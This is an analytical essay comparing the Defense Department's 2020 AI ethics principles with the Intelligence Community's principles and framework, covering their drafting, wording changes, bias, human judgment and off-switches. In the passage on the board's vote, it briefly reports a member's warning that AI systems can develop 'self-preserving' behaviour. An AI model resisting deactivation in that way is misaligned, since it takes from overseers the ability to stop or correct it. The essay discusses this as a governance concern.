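# The Pentagon's AI principles and the Intelligence Community's 2020 AI ethics principles

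## What did the Pentagon adopt in February 2020, and where did it come from?

In 2020 two parts of the United States government published ethical principles for artificial intelligence (AI). The Department of Defense (DoD), which runs the armed forces, adopted five principles in February. In July the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's intelligence agencies, released six, along with a longer framework of questions for people who buy, build or use AI. *Intelligence Agencies Release AI Ethics Principles* (Breaking Defense, 2020) called the July principles an "explicit complement" to the Pentagon's. People often make the stronger claim that the DoD text was the template for the intelligence one, because the two documents came out only five months apart, cover much of the same ground, and both apply to some agencies.

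The Intelligence Community (IC) had 17 member agencies in 2020. Eight were part of DoD, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020): the National Security Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the National Reconnaissance Office and the intelligence arms of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force. ODNI and the Central Intelligence Agency belong to no department. The other seven are parts of other departments; the Federal Bureau of Investigation, for example, is in the Department of Justice. The Space Force did not join until January 2021, as Albon reported in *Space Force officially joins U.S. intelligence community* (2021).

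An analyst at the National Security Agency therefore came under DoD's principles in February 2020 and also under ODNI's in July. The South China Morning Post's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles* reports that DoD intended its principles to apply to intelligence-gathering and surveillance.

### Project Maven and the board's study

The DoD principles stem partly from a dispute at Google over Project Maven, the Pentagon's flagship AI project, which used AI to pick out objects in military drone video. Google was the Pentagon's partner on the project. Officials insisted that the software would only lighten the work of human analysts. They also acknowledged, according to Defense One's *Pentagon Seeks a List of Ethical Principles for Using AI in War* (2019), that the larger aim was to help the military do its job better, which sometimes means finding and killing people. About 4,000 Google employees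 signed a protest letter in April 2018, according to *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018). Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons.

DoD needed Silicon Valley's engineers. Klare (2019) wrote in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* that the department's leaders feared more refusals of this kind and wanted to show that they took ethics seriously. In July 2018 the department asked the Defense Innovation Board (DIB), an independent committee of outside advisers, to work on a set of principles. The board's chair at the time was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google.

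Maven was one of several reasons for the principles. DoD's existing policy, a four-page directive from 2012, covered autonomy in weapons but not AI that makes predictions or advises commanders. In the defense authorization act for 2019, Congress also called for a senior official to help develop ethical policies for military AI. That duty went to the director of the Joint AI Center (JAIC), DoD's new coordinating office for AI. The supporting document to the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* cites this mandate. Accounts differ slightly on who asked for the principles. Klare attributed the request to Defense Secretary Jim Mattis, while the board's executive director, Josh Marcuse, told Defense One that it came from DoD's chief information officer, Dana Deasy, with Mattis's full support.

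The study took 15 months. The board held expert roundtables at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, and planned a public listening session alongside each. The public session at Harvard did not take place because a government shutdown had closed the office that must publish notice of such meetings, but the other two went ahead. The guests ranged from Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, to Marta Kosmyna of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty against fully autonomous weapons. A working group from roughly 25 organisations, with officials from partner countries, met monthly to help with the study.

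The board also tested its draft on people who would have to follow it. It ran a classified "red team" session, in which participants attack a proposal to find its weak points, and a tabletop exercise, which takes officials through realistic scenarios. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilians scrutinized the text. The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, the main report of October 2019, reports that more than 100 experts contributed in all and that the public sent in almost 200 pages of comments. The Department of Defense's *Public Comments* (2019) includes official submissions from the Red Cross and the Arms Control Association, as well as one from an employee of the weapons maker Raytheon.

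The Defense Innovation Board's members started with 25 draft principles and cut them to five, according to Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks 'off switch' to keep rogue AI in check*. They approved the five at Georgetown University on 31 October 2019, with "all in favor", according to the board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019). The board could only advise, so the decision lay with Mattis's successor, Mark Esper, who directed Deasy to adopt the principles formally. A Department of Defense memorandum of May 2021 dates the adoption to 21 February 2020. Deasy announced it on 24 February.

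### The five principles

The Department of Defense's announcement that day, *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, states each principle in a single sentence. DoD explained the principles only briefly, so the best guide to their meaning is the board's supporting document, though the board does not speak for DoD.

*Responsible* means people answer for AI, from its development through its use. The Defense Innovation Board reasoned that AI systems are tools without legal or moral agency, so responsibility has to stay with humans. It described three layers of responsibility. Officials who design, buy and test a system are responsible before anyone uses it. Commanders and operators are responsible during combat, and they need enough training and information to make an informed choice. After the fighting, individuals answer to military justice and the state is responsible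 under international law.

DoD personnel must exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and critics objected to the word "appropriate". Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who had attended one of the board's roundtables, said that it "is open to a lot of interpretations" and worried that the principles were "a bit of an ethics-washing project", according to Fortune's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020). The board had anticipated the complaint. It took the standard from the 2012 directive and repeated US diplomats' 2016 argument that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon and situation. That is a decent reason for a flexible word, but the word gives outsiders no way to tell when DoD has fallen short.

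*Equitable* means that DoD will take deliberate steps against unintended bias. The board avoided the more common word "fair" because the military wants an advantage large enough to deter fights, rather than a fair fight. It also considered some bias desirable, since a targeting system should lean towards enemy combatants and away from civilians. The board expected this principle to matter more outside combat, for instance when software that helps decide promotions learns from records that reflect old prejudices.

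*Traceable* means that the relevant people understand how a system works and can audit its methods and data. During development, this calls for documenting where the data came from and what assumptions went into collecting it. Once a system is in use, the board suggested logging who used it and for what purpose, reviewing operations afterward, and automatically testing the system on hypothetical cases to check for bias or brittleness.

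*Reliable* means that a system has explicit, well-defined uses and that DoD tests its safety, security and effectiveness for those uses throughout its life. Testing is hard when a system keeps learning after deployment, because the version in use a month later may differ from the one testers approved. The board conceded that when several AI systems work in layers, adequate testing of the whole "may in fact be impossible".

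*Governable* means that a system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that DoD can stop it if it misbehaves. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's director, said "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" such systems, according to PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*.

The principles apply to both combat and non-combat functions. DoD presented them as an addition to existing law: the Constitution, the statutes that govern the armed forces, treaties and the law of war. The law of war is the international law on conduct in armed conflict. Among other things, it requires forces to distinguish combatants from civilians and to avoid excessive incidental harm. The board stressed that these duties fall on people, not weapons, so they stay the same when DoD adds AI to a weapon.

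The board acknowledged that DoD had no formal ethics framework for non-combat work, which it said included intelligence, surveillance, logistics and personnel. It also warned that AI could make it easier to collect and combine data on US persons (mainly citizens and permanent residents). Yet none of the five principles contains the words "privacy" or "civil liberties".

DoD made the JAIC the focal point for putting the principles into practice. The centre already ran working groups with the armed services, and Shanahan had hired an AI ethicist. A separate steering group was to produce detailed guidance, but officials declined to name its members, Nextgov's *DOD releases first AI ethics principles* (2020) reported. Officials said DoD would not field systems that failed to meet the principles. For contractors, though, Shanahan spoke only of "non-obligatory language in contracts" and said he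 was not suggesting enforcement at the beginning.

### From the board's draft to the adopted text

Shanahan attributed most of the differences between the board's wording and DoD's to lawyers, and said that the final version kept "the spirit and intent" of the original, according to Air Force Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence*. The main changes are these:

| Principle | DIB, October 2019 | DoD, February 2020 |
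|---|---|---|
| Responsible | "Human beings" are responsible for "development, deployment, use, and outcomes" | "DoD personnel" are responsible for "development, deployment, and use" |
| Equitable | "avoid unintended bias" that would "inadvertently cause harm to persons" | "minimize unintended bias" |
| Traceable | "technical experts" understand the technology | "relevant personnel" understand it |
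| Reliable | test "safety, security, and robustness" | test "safety, security, and effectiveness" |
| Governable | "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" | "the ability to disengage or deactivate" |

Dropping "outcomes" is probably the most important change. An officer remains responsible for using a system, but the principle no longer makes anyone expressly responsible for what the system does. This may change little in combat, where the law of war binds commanders anyway, but it matters more for something like a promotion tool, which that law does not cover. Changing "human beings" to "DoD personnel" also narrows the principle. Taken literally, the new wording leaves out the contractors who build systems for DoD, although the board had wanted vendors and contractors to think about responsibility from the outset.

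"Minimize" is a weaker requirement than "avoid", since DoD can minimize bias and still knowingly field a system that has some. But the same edit removed the condition about harm to persons, so the adopted principle covers unintended bias of any kind, including bias that only makes an analysis worse.

Shanahan gave "relevant personnel" as an example of an improvement, calling it broader than "technical experts". It is broader, since it can include the commander who relies on a system as well as the engineer who built it, but DoD decides who is relevant. The board had also asked for something bigger, that DoD's whole discipline of AI engineering be "sufficiently advanced" for experts to understand its systems. DoD turned this into a requirement on the systems themselves.

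The wording on switching off AI systems changed twice before DoD adopted it. The subject dominated the board's discussion on the day of the vote, when Danny Hillis, a member who had built AI systems, warned that they can develop behaviour that is "kind of self-preserving". The draft included an ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems that showed unintended behaviour. According to Klare, some members thought this left too much to chance, and the board added the words "human or automated". DoD removed those words, which left its version very close to the draft.

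How much was lost is debatable. "Human or automated" was a compromise, and it already allowed a system that only another machine could stop. The board had also decided not to require that every AI system can be disabled completely, because DoD has conventional weapons that nobody can recall after a certain point. Still, the adopted text no longer mentions a human operating the switch. It also doesn't mention automatic shutdown, which the Arms Control Association had urged for autonomous systems that lose contact with their operators.

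Despite these edits, DoD kept most of the board's text. The five principles have the same names, in the same order. Under "traceable", the adopted version repeats twelve consecutive words from the board's text ("possess an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods"), and another eleven shortly after. Elsewhere DoD mostly kept the order of the clauses and replaced single words, changing "should" to "will" throughout. It also credited the board in the first sentence of its announcement. This close borrowing gives a standard for judging whether ODNI borrowed from DoD in turn.

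Shared vocabulary alone is much weaker evidence. The board chose "traceable" to match the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which the United States and 42 other countries had approved in May 2019, and "appropriate levels of judgment" came from the 2012 directive. Another agency could have taken the same words from those sources without reading the DoD principles.

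## What do the Intelligence Community's principles say, and how do they differ?

John Ratcliffe, then Director of National Intelligence, approved the IC's principles in June 2020, according to Breaking Defense, and ODNI released them on 23 July. The Defense Innovation Board had explained its reasoning in an 80-page document. ODNI published nothing comparable, so the best guides to what the IC principles mean are the six-page framework that accompanies them and officials' remarks to reporters.

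In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The IC's website now lists its framework under a new title, *Super Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community*, and its principles under a matching one.

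### The six principles

Each principle in the *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community* consists of a title and one or two sentences.

*Respect the Law and Act with Integrity* commits agencies to use AI in a way that respects "human dignity, rights, and freedoms" and to comply with the law and with policies that protect privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Agencies already had these legal duties. The principles are general norms for applying the existing rules and, according to a note under them, do not modify any law, executive order or policy.

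In *Transparent and Accountable*, agencies promise "appropriate transparency to the public and our customers", within the limits of secrecy and technology. The customers are the policymakers who read intelligence. Agencies also promise to set up ways to identify who is responsible for "the use of AI and its outcomes". DoD had cut the word "outcomes" from its own principle on responsibility.

*Objective and Equitable* means that agencies take "affirmative steps to identify and mitigate bias". The reason given is the IC's commitment to objective intelligence.

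*Human-Centered Development and Use* means that people temper the technology's recommendations with their own judgment, especially when an action could deprive someone of constitutional rights or interfere with civil liberties.

*Secure and Resilient* covers reliability, security, accuracy and protection against "adversarial influence". In March 2020, Federal News Network described one worry, that adversaries might deliberately bias an AI system so that it produces incorrect analysis.

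*Informed by Science and Technology* commits agencies to work with one another and with outside scientists and technologists, so they can use new research and good practice from companies and other public bodies.

### How the framework works

The idea for a framework came from the IC's own data scientists. Ben Huebner, who headed ODNI's Civil Liberties, Privacy, and Transparency Office, recalled in C4ISRNET's *The intelligence community is developing its own AI ethics* (2020) that they told him they cared about the principles too, but asked, "What do you actually want us to do?" Data scientists, lawyers and privacy officers from across the IC then wrote the framework together, according to FedScoop's *ODNI issues guiding principles for ethical artificial intelligence*.

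The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* (2020) covers ten topics: purpose, legal obligations, human judgment, bias, testing, versions, documentation, explainability, periodic review, and stewardship, which concerns who looks after a system and who retires it. Each topic has a short introduction and a list of questions. The lists total almost 60 bullet points, many with several questions in them. Under "purpose", for example, staff should consider whether a method without AI could reach the same goal at lower risk. Under "human judgment", they should name the accountable person and check that this person knows about the role.

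The introduction says that the guide "is not a checklist" and that some of it won't apply in every case. Officials gave two reasons for this approach. Dean Souleles, ODNI's chief technology adviser, thought it was too early for "a long list of dos and don'ts", according to C4ISRNET's *Intel community releases framework for ethically using artificial intelligence* (2020). Huebner told reporters that ODNI was writing for 17 agencies with different missions and legal powers, while DoD was writing for one department, according to Federal News Network.

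Two of the topics, versions and periodic review, address a problem with machine learning. The IC had used automated analysis for decades, but its checks relied on programs staying the same between reviews. A program that keeps learning from new data changes between reviews, and Huebner pointed out that because no human makes these changes, nobody necessarily knows about them. Agencies therefore need to record which version produced which output and check each system at set intervals.

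The framework contains a few firm requirements. Agencies must test every system for accuracy before deployment and decide beforehand who will maintain, monitor and decommission it. For nearly everything else, any answer is acceptable. For example, a team could conclude that a method without AI would be less risky, record that conclusion and still build the AI.

Answering the framework's questions produces a written record. When reporters asked how ODNI would verify that agencies were following the framework, Huebner pointed to this documentation, which lawyers, inspectors general and privacy officers could inspect. The record helps an inspector who is already looking at a system, but it doesn't stop a bad system from going into use.

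### Where the two sets match

The two sets of principles match fully on only one point, the commitment to act against bias. The table below compares the six IC principles, in order, with the DoD's, then adds the one DoD principle that has no IC counterpart. It does not cover the framework.

| IC principle | Nearest DoD principle | Match | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect the Law and Act with Integrity | None | Missing from DoD's five | DoD mentions existing law only in the text around its principles |
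| Transparent and Accountable | Responsible; Traceable | Partial | Both make people answerable for AI; only the IC promises transparency to the public |
| Objective and Equitable | Equitable | Full | DoD specifies "unintended" bias |
| Human-Centered Development and Use | Responsible | Partial | Both call for human judgment; only the IC singles out constitutional rights and civil liberties |
| Secure and Resilient | Reliable | Partial | Both cover security; only DoD requires well-defined uses and testing |
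| Informed by Science and Technology | None | Missing from DoD's five | Only the IC commits to working with outside scientists |
| None | Governable | Missing from the IC's six | Only DoD requires the ability to disengage or deactivate a system |

The most obvious omission from the IC's principles is an off switch, though the framework partly addresses it. Under "stewardship", agencies should decide who receives complaints that a system no longer meets the framework, and whether that person has the authority to "modify, limit, or stop the use of the AI". AFCEA's *Intelligence Applies Ethics to Artificial Intelligence* took this to include stopping a system completely.

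But DoD's principle requires that the system itself be built so it can be switched off, whereas the IC asks whether anyone in the organisation has the authority to stop using it, and "no" is a permissible answer. This difference matters more for a weapon or a cyber system that acts by itself than for a program that drafts transcripts, which an analyst can simply stop reading. In its supporting document, the Defense Innovation Board warned that such autonomous systems on opposing sides might interact too quickly for anyone to find a way to de-escalate, and suggested limits modelled on the "circuit breakers" that halt stock trading when prices hit a threshold. However, DoD's one-sentence principle doesn't identify who may switch a system off, which is the subject of the IC's question.

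The framework is stronger on well-defined uses. It calls for AI to serve "a defined purpose" and for agencies to document what a system is for, what it is not for, and which uses its designers had in mind. Huebner considered reuse a bigger danger than tools built for a single job. He warned at a conference in March 2020 that a tool might work so well "that someone steals it to do something else" without checking what data had gone into it, Federal News Network reported. Together with the requirement to test, the purpose and documentation provisions bring the IC close to DoD's "reliable" principle, although the commitment is in guidance rather than in the principles themselves.

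The IC's promise of public transparency has no equivalent in DoD's principles. DoD's "traceable" principle does call for "transparent and auditable" methods, but the purpose is to help "relevant personnel" understand them. The IC's promise refers to transparency principles that ODNI issued in 2015. These call on agencies to proactively make information public and to protect information about intelligence sources and methods.

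It is hard to tell how much the public gains. Huebner said agencies would discuss some uses "in general terms" and named voice-to-text software as one area of current work. For classified uses, Breaking Defense expected accountability to come mainly from internal legal reviews and classified assessments by inspectors general, neither of which outsiders can check.

The emphasis on rights reflects the work of intelligence agencies, which collect information about people, sometimes including Americans. DoD personnel must also obey the Constitution, but the IC goes further by making a threat to someone's rights a reason for closer human involvement. Under its framework, agencies should also ask what legal limits apply to each data source, such as whether the Privacy Act restricts personal data to uses compatible with the original purpose.

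DoD relied heavily on outside experts when it developed its principles, but none of the five principles requires it to keep doing so. Separately from the principles, the Defense Innovation Board had recommended an annual conference with outside participants and a university research project on AI safety as ways to carry them out.

### Unintended and undesired bias

DoD's "equitable" principle is about *unintended* bias. The IC principle refers simply to "bias", but the framework narrows this to *undesired* bias, which it defines as bias that could undermine the validity and reliability of analysis, harm individuals or affect civil liberties.

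The framework needs the narrower term because intelligence agencies bias their systems on purpose. They choose data and design models to screen out irrelevant information, focus on particular foreign targets, and minimise the collection and use of information about US persons. The first two kinds of filtering make the work manageable, and the third protects privacy. A system with no bias in this broad sense would collect information on everybody equally, which would remove that privacy protection.

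The Defense Innovation Board had likewise defended deliberate bias in targeting systems, but the DoD and IC terms cover different biases. "Unintended" depends on what the designers meant to do, while "undesired" depends on the effect. Suppose a team leaves a minority dialect out of its training data to save money, knowing that accuracy will suffer. The bias is intentional, so DoD's principle, read literally, doesn't cover it, but the IC's definition does because the bias makes the analysis less reliable. An accidental bias with no effect on accuracy or on anybody's rights falls under DoD's principle but not under the IC's definition.

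The IC's test seems better for people affected by a system, because it also covers planned harm. But agencies are only expected to mitigate undesired bias "to the greatest extent practicable without undermining [the AI's] efficacy and utility", and they should also decide how much bias they are willing to accept.

The IC's word "objective" has a precedent in its rules for analysts. Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), set the standards for all intelligence analysis five years before the AI principles. It requires analysts to work "with objectivity and with awareness of their own assumptions and reasoning" and to use methods that "reveal and mitigate bias". The framework cites the directive as its authority on bias but misquotes "assumptions and reasoning" as "assumptions and risks".

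The board's supporting document disagrees little with this standard in practice, though it seems to reject it. A footnote argues that every AI system reflects some choice of data and measures, so "continual emphasis on complete objectivity is misleading". Souleles also said that every algorithm and dataset has bias, according to Defense One's *New Intelligence-Community AI Principles Seek to Make Tools Useful — and Law-Abiding* (2020). He wanted analysts to know the biases in their data and account for them in their conclusions, as they already do with human sources. Directive 203 likewise requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources and explain their uncertainty. Objectivity in this sense means being open about bias, which an agency can do even if its AI system isn't neutral.

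### Human judgment

Neither set of principles uses the phrase "human in the loop", which means that a person must approve or carry out a step before a system's output takes effect. DoD's principle calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and the IC's calls for human judgment that tempers technological guidance. Federal News Network reported in July 2020 that the IC did not use the same "human in the loop" terminology as DoD's AI principles, wrongly implying that DoD's principles contained the phrase.

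Huebner had explained in March that a "human-centered" approach would not always require a human in the loop. He focused on where in the process a person would be most useful and what that person needed to know. The framework takes a similar approach. The degree of human involvement depends on the assessed risk, and agencies should ask at what points, "if any", the decision process requires a human. If constitutional rights or civil liberties are at stake, they should work out how to ensure that an individual human is involved and accountable. They should also consider whether adding a human might introduce new errors, such as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

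Souleles sounded stricter. The military may need AI to make some tactical decisions faster than a human can, such as identifying incoming fire, but he said that the IC can't outsource its decisions. For example, he said software can count the planes on a runway in satellite images every day with high confidence, but it can't determine why there are fewer than yesterday, where they went, or what a country's leaders intended by moving them. This is consistent with Huebner's position, because the count can run without a human in the loop as long as an analyst draws the conclusions.

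Souleles described the second task as beyond "current generations of technology", but language models can now readily suggest reasons why an air force might have moved its planes. An analyst still has to judge whether a suggestion is right and answer for it, so the case for human judgment in 2026 rests more on accountability than on what software can't do.

The same concern lies behind the framework's terms *explainability*, which means understanding how a system works in general, and *interpretability*, which means understanding why it produced a particular result. Huebner said that presidents ask their briefers how they know something, and that "that's kind of what the algorithm is telling us" is not an acceptable reply. The framework therefore has staff prepare an answer to "How do you know this?" DoD's "traceable" principle also calls for understanding the technology, but it is written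 for the people who build and operate a system, whereas the IC has to satisfy a reader who may never see the system.

### One tool under both documents

Huebner's example shows how the two documents would apply to the same problem. A voice-to-text tool learns mostly from recordings of one regional dialect. An agency then uses it on another dialect of what is supposedly the same language, and the tool makes many more mistakes.

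The following figures are invented. Dialect A makes up 90% of the speech in the training and test recordings, and dialect B the other 10%. The tool gets 8% of words wrong in dialect A and 30% in dialect B. Its error rate on the whole test set is then

0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 30% = 10.2%.

The agency sends the tool to a region where 80% of the speech is in dialect B. The error rate there is

0.2 × 8% + 0.8 × 30% = 25.6%.

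The tool hasn't changed, but it now gets about one word in four wrong instead of one in ten. Anyone who has seen only the 10.2% figure will trust the transcripts too much.

Under the DoD principles, "traceable" means that the people who rely on the tool should know where the recordings came from. "Reliable" requires an explicit, "well-defined" use and testing for that use, so much depends on how narrowly DoD reads "well-defined". If the approved use is transcribing dialect A, DoD would have to define and test a new use for the new region, and the testing would reveal the 30% error rate. If the approved use is transcribing the language as a whole, the average error rate could hide the problem.

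"Equitable" would then call for deliberate steps to close the gap between the dialects, such as collecting more recordings of dialect B. "Governable" requires DoD to be able to detect the problem and switch the tool off. "Responsible" means that whoever decides to use the tool anyway remains responsible for that use. None of the five principles sets a maximum error rate.

The IC framework doesn't set one either, but its questions lead more directly to the problem. One is whether the data are "representative of the intended domain". They are not, since dialect B makes up 10% of the recordings but 80% of the speech in the region. Another is how errors would affect the mission and the people under analysis. A missed word could hide a threat, and a wrong one could put an innocent speaker under suspicion. The framework also includes questions about whether users would tolerate this margin of error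 and how they will learn about it. Huebner said in March that if a tool has a higher error rate for the main population in a region, "we better know that".

If the agency decides that a rough transcript is better than none, it should label the text as AI output and decide when a person should be involved. For example, a linguist might listen to the original recording of any passage that an analyst wants to quote. If a transcript could lead to action against someone with constitutional rights, the agency should have a plan for involving an accountable human before it acts. The analyst should then tell policymakers in the report that the evidence comes from software that gets about three words in ten wrong in this dialect. DoD's principles don't require this disclosure, but an analyst at the National Security Agency would still have to make it, because Directive 203 also applies to intelligence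 analysis inside DoD.

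## Did the Pentagon's principles serve as the template?

Calling the DoD principles a "template" for the IC's could mean four things. ODNI could have copied the text, or it could have followed DoD's example in publishing principles at all. The two organisations could have worked on the principles together. Or both could have drawn on ideas that were already common.

| Meaning of "template" | What would show it | Support in the record |
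|---|---|---|
| ODNI copied DoD's text | Long runs of the same words, or the same names and order | Almost none |
| ODNI followed DoD's example | Signs that ODNI started work, or went public, because DoD had | Plausible but unproven |
| The two worked together | Shared meetings, drafts or authors | Good for contact, none for joint drafting |
| Both used common ideas | The same themes in earlier documents by others | Strong |

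There is little evidence, and most of it comes from Huebner's remarks at a conference in March 2020 and on a call with reporters in July. He was presenting his own office's policy, so he had reasons to stress both that it was original and that it was unsurprising. A brief search found no published study of the drafting and no detailed account by the drafters.

### The order of events

The main dates in 2020 are these:

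- 24 February: DoD announces its five principles.
- 4 March: Huebner previews the IC principles at a conference of the Intelligence and National Security Alliance, an association for intelligence professionals.
- June: Ratcliffe approves the IC principles, and ODNI dates version 1.0 of the framework to this month.
- 23 July: ODNI releases both documents.

Huebner gave his preview only nine days after DoD's announcement, and he said then that the IC had been doing its own work on AI ethics "for quite a bit of time", C4ISRNET reported. He also seems to have had much of the list already. He spoke of "transparency and accountability", systems that are "secure and resilient" and, according to Federal News Network, a "human-centered approach". These phrases match the titles of three of the six principles that ODNI released in July. ODNI is unlikely to have got that far in nine days, so DoD's adoption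 probably didn't start the work.

The Defense Innovation Board's study might have prompted ODNI's work, though. The board published its draft in October 2019 and had been holding public sessions since that spring. Huebner gave no starting date for ODNI's work, and "quite a bit of time" could mean four months or two years. If ODNI began after October, the board's draft may well have prompted it.

ODNI was planning AI policies before then. Its AI strategy, *The AIM Initiative*, dates from January 2019, nine months before the board's draft. The strategy promised that ODNI would consult lawyers and civil liberties and privacy staff when it wrote policies on matters such as buying AI and protecting the integrity of analysis. But it contains no ethical principles. Its "guiding principles" are mostly about investment, data sharing and staff, and one purpose of the policy work was to remove barriers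 to sharing information. So the strategy shows that the people who later wrote the IC principles had a role in AI policy by early 2019, but not that they had started on ethics.

### Did ODNI follow DoD's example?

The claim that the Pentagon's principles served as the template rests mainly on one news outlet. Federal News Network described the coming IC principles in March as "building off" DoD's, and wrote in July that the IC was "following in the footsteps" of DoD and that its documents "draw inspiration" from DoD's principles. The same reporter wrote both articles, and neither quotes an official saying so. The reporter had heard Huebner speak and may have had good grounds for the description, but it could equally be a natural way to introduce the second of two similar announcements.

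Other journalists described the link differently. Breaking Defense called the IC principles an "explicit complement" to the Pentagon's, which means that the two sets fit together but doesn't imply that the later one was based on the earlier. The IC principles never mention DoD's, so "explicit" overstates the link. AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, covered the release in its magazine without mentioning DoD.

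DoD's example could still have influenced the decision to publish. Intelligence agencies could have kept their principles internal, and DoD's announcement made that more awkward, especially for the eight agencies that belong to both DoD and the IC. But ODNI had other reasons to publish. It had issued transparency principles in 2015, and the IC already had a set of Principles of Professional Ethics, so the IC was familiar with short public lists of principles before DoD published one on AI.

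### Did ODNI copy the text?

The six IC principles share little wording with DoD's five. The longest run of words they have in common is four, "and use of AI". Their names and order also differ, and the only DoD name that appears in an IC title is "equitable", in "Objective and Equitable". By contrast, DoD's final version closely copied the board's draft. The two share twelve consecutive words at one point, and GovCIO Media's *Defense Department Officially Adopts AI Ethics Principles* called them "just about identical".

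One pair of sentences looks similar. DoD will "take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias", while the IC will "take affirmative steps to identify and mitigate bias". If ODNI adapted any sentence from DoD, it was probably this one. But Directive 203 already contained the words "mitigate bias", and "affirmative steps" is a stock phrase in American legal writing, so ODNI could have written the sentence without borrowing from DoD.

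The IC principles include the word "outcomes", which DoD deleted from the board's October draft. This also suggests, weakly, that ODNI drew on the board's draft rather than DoD's version, but the word is common and ODNI could easily have chosen it independently.

ODNI's omission of DoD's off switch is more telling than what the two lists share. Most organisations that write AI principles promise fairness and accountability, so finding both in two lists proves little. The off switch is much more distinctive, and someone working from DoD's list would have had to remove it deliberately. That is possible, but it leaves ODNI's list without what would have been the best sign of borrowing.

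The IC also named its sources, and DoD was not among them. It said its AI principles "supplement" its Principles of Professional Ethics, and its framework cites the IC's transparency principles and Directive 203. DoD, by contrast, credited the board when it announced its own principles. ODNI might have had a diplomatic reason to leave DoD out, because it was writing for agencies such as the CIA that don't answer to the Secretary of Defense. The missing credit is therefore weaker evidence than the wording.

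Two of Huebner's remarks are weaker evidence against copying than they appear. Federal News Network reported him as saying that the IC couldn't "copy-and-paste" from other AI frameworks because it had found no equivalent that addressed its concerns, but "copy-and-paste" was the reporter's phrase. C4ISRNET quoted him directly as saying that "our ethical framework" had no equivalent "in either the public or the private sector", and he was referring to the framework, not the six principles. In the same talk he said that none of the principles would be a surprise.

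The lack of shared wording suggests that the drafters didn't start from DoD's text. His point in July that ODNI was writing for 17 agencies rather than one department is weaker evidence, because they could have adapted DoD's text by replacing "DoD personnel" with a term that also covered the CIA and the FBI, much as DoD had edited the board's draft.

### Did the two work together?

Huebner said in March that ODNI had been "very integrated" with the work of the JAIC and others, and that "there's a lot of consensus here", Federal News Network reported. C4ISRNET paraphrased him as saying that ODNI had "worked closely" with the JAIC on the issue. His account is the best evidence of a direct connection because he is a named official who led the work at ODNI.

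It is less clear what the contact involved. The JAIC did not write DoD's principles. Its main job was to help DoD put them into practice, although Schmidt, the board's chair, also called its director one of the "champions of this effort". ODNI could therefore have worked closely with the JAIC on testing or training without either side editing the other's text.

Intelligence officials may also have influenced the DoD principles. The Department of Defense's *Defense Innovation Board Recommends AI Ethical Guidelines* (2019) reports that experts from the intelligence community took part in the Defense Innovation Board's two practical exercises. The board mentions only "DoD leaders and personnel" in its own account. Both descriptions could be accurate, because an expert from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, for instance, belongs to both groups. If so, some intelligence agencies had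 a say in the DoD principles through the exercises, but that isn't evidence that ODNI did. The board's list of organisations in its monthly working group includes the JAIC and all the armed services but doesn't name ODNI, though it ends with unspecified "other Components".

The credits on the IC side don't mention DoD either. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Releases Artificial Intelligence Principles and Framework* (2020) attributes the framework to IC data scientists, privacy and civil liberties officers and "other key stakeholders". The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Ethical AI, Essential for the IC* credits the same groups with the principles as well. The JAIC could be among the "other key stakeholders", and some of the data scientists probably worked for agencies inside DoD and already knew its principles. Neither possibility would show joint drafting without a shared draft or an official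 who described one.

### Ideas that were already common

By 2019 so many organisations had published AI principles that researchers were mapping them. The Defense Innovation Board reviewed the existing sets before it wrote its own. Its supporting document cites a project at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center that found nine recurring themes: human rights, the promotion of human values, professional responsibility, human control of technology, fairness, transparency, safety and security, accountability, and privacy.

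All six IC principles and all five of DoD's fit somewhere on Harvard's list, although the IC's "Informed by Science and Technology" fits only loosely, under professional responsibility. The IC principles cover more of the list because they include respect for rights and protection of privacy, which DoD's don't. ODNI must have found those two themes somewhere else, most likely in the laws and rules that its agencies already followed.

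Several practical concerns in the IC framework also appear in *The AIM Initiative*, which ODNI wrote before the board had a draft. *The AIM Initiative* warns that an image classifier trained on pictures taken from the ground may fail on pictures taken from above. A transcription tool trained on the wrong dialect has the same problem. The strategy also warns that real-world data change over time, so models need monitoring, and that very small changes to an image can fool a classifier. It calls for systems that can explain their decisions to users and overseers, which is close to the framework's question "How do you know this?" Machine-learning researchers knew these problems well by 2019, so neither ODNI nor DoD needed to learn about them from the other.

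Some of the same people were also spreading similar ideas across the government. Schmidt chaired both the Defense Innovation Board and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that reported to Congress and took part in the board's working group. On 22 July 2020, the day before the IC release, the commission's *Key Considerations for Responsible Development & Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) recommended practices to DoD, the IC and other security agencies. This came too late to influence the IC principles, which Ratcliffe had approved in June, but it shows that DoD and the IC were getting advice from overlapping groups of advisers.

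Common themes don't imply much agreement on substance. The board also cited researchers at ETH Zurich, who found broad consensus on a handful of principles, such as transparency and fairness, but substantial disagreement about what they meant. The board wondered whether some of the consensus was just "terminological bandwagoning". Huebner's "lot of consensus" may have been of this kind, since it is much easier to agree that AI should be accountable than on who may switch it off.

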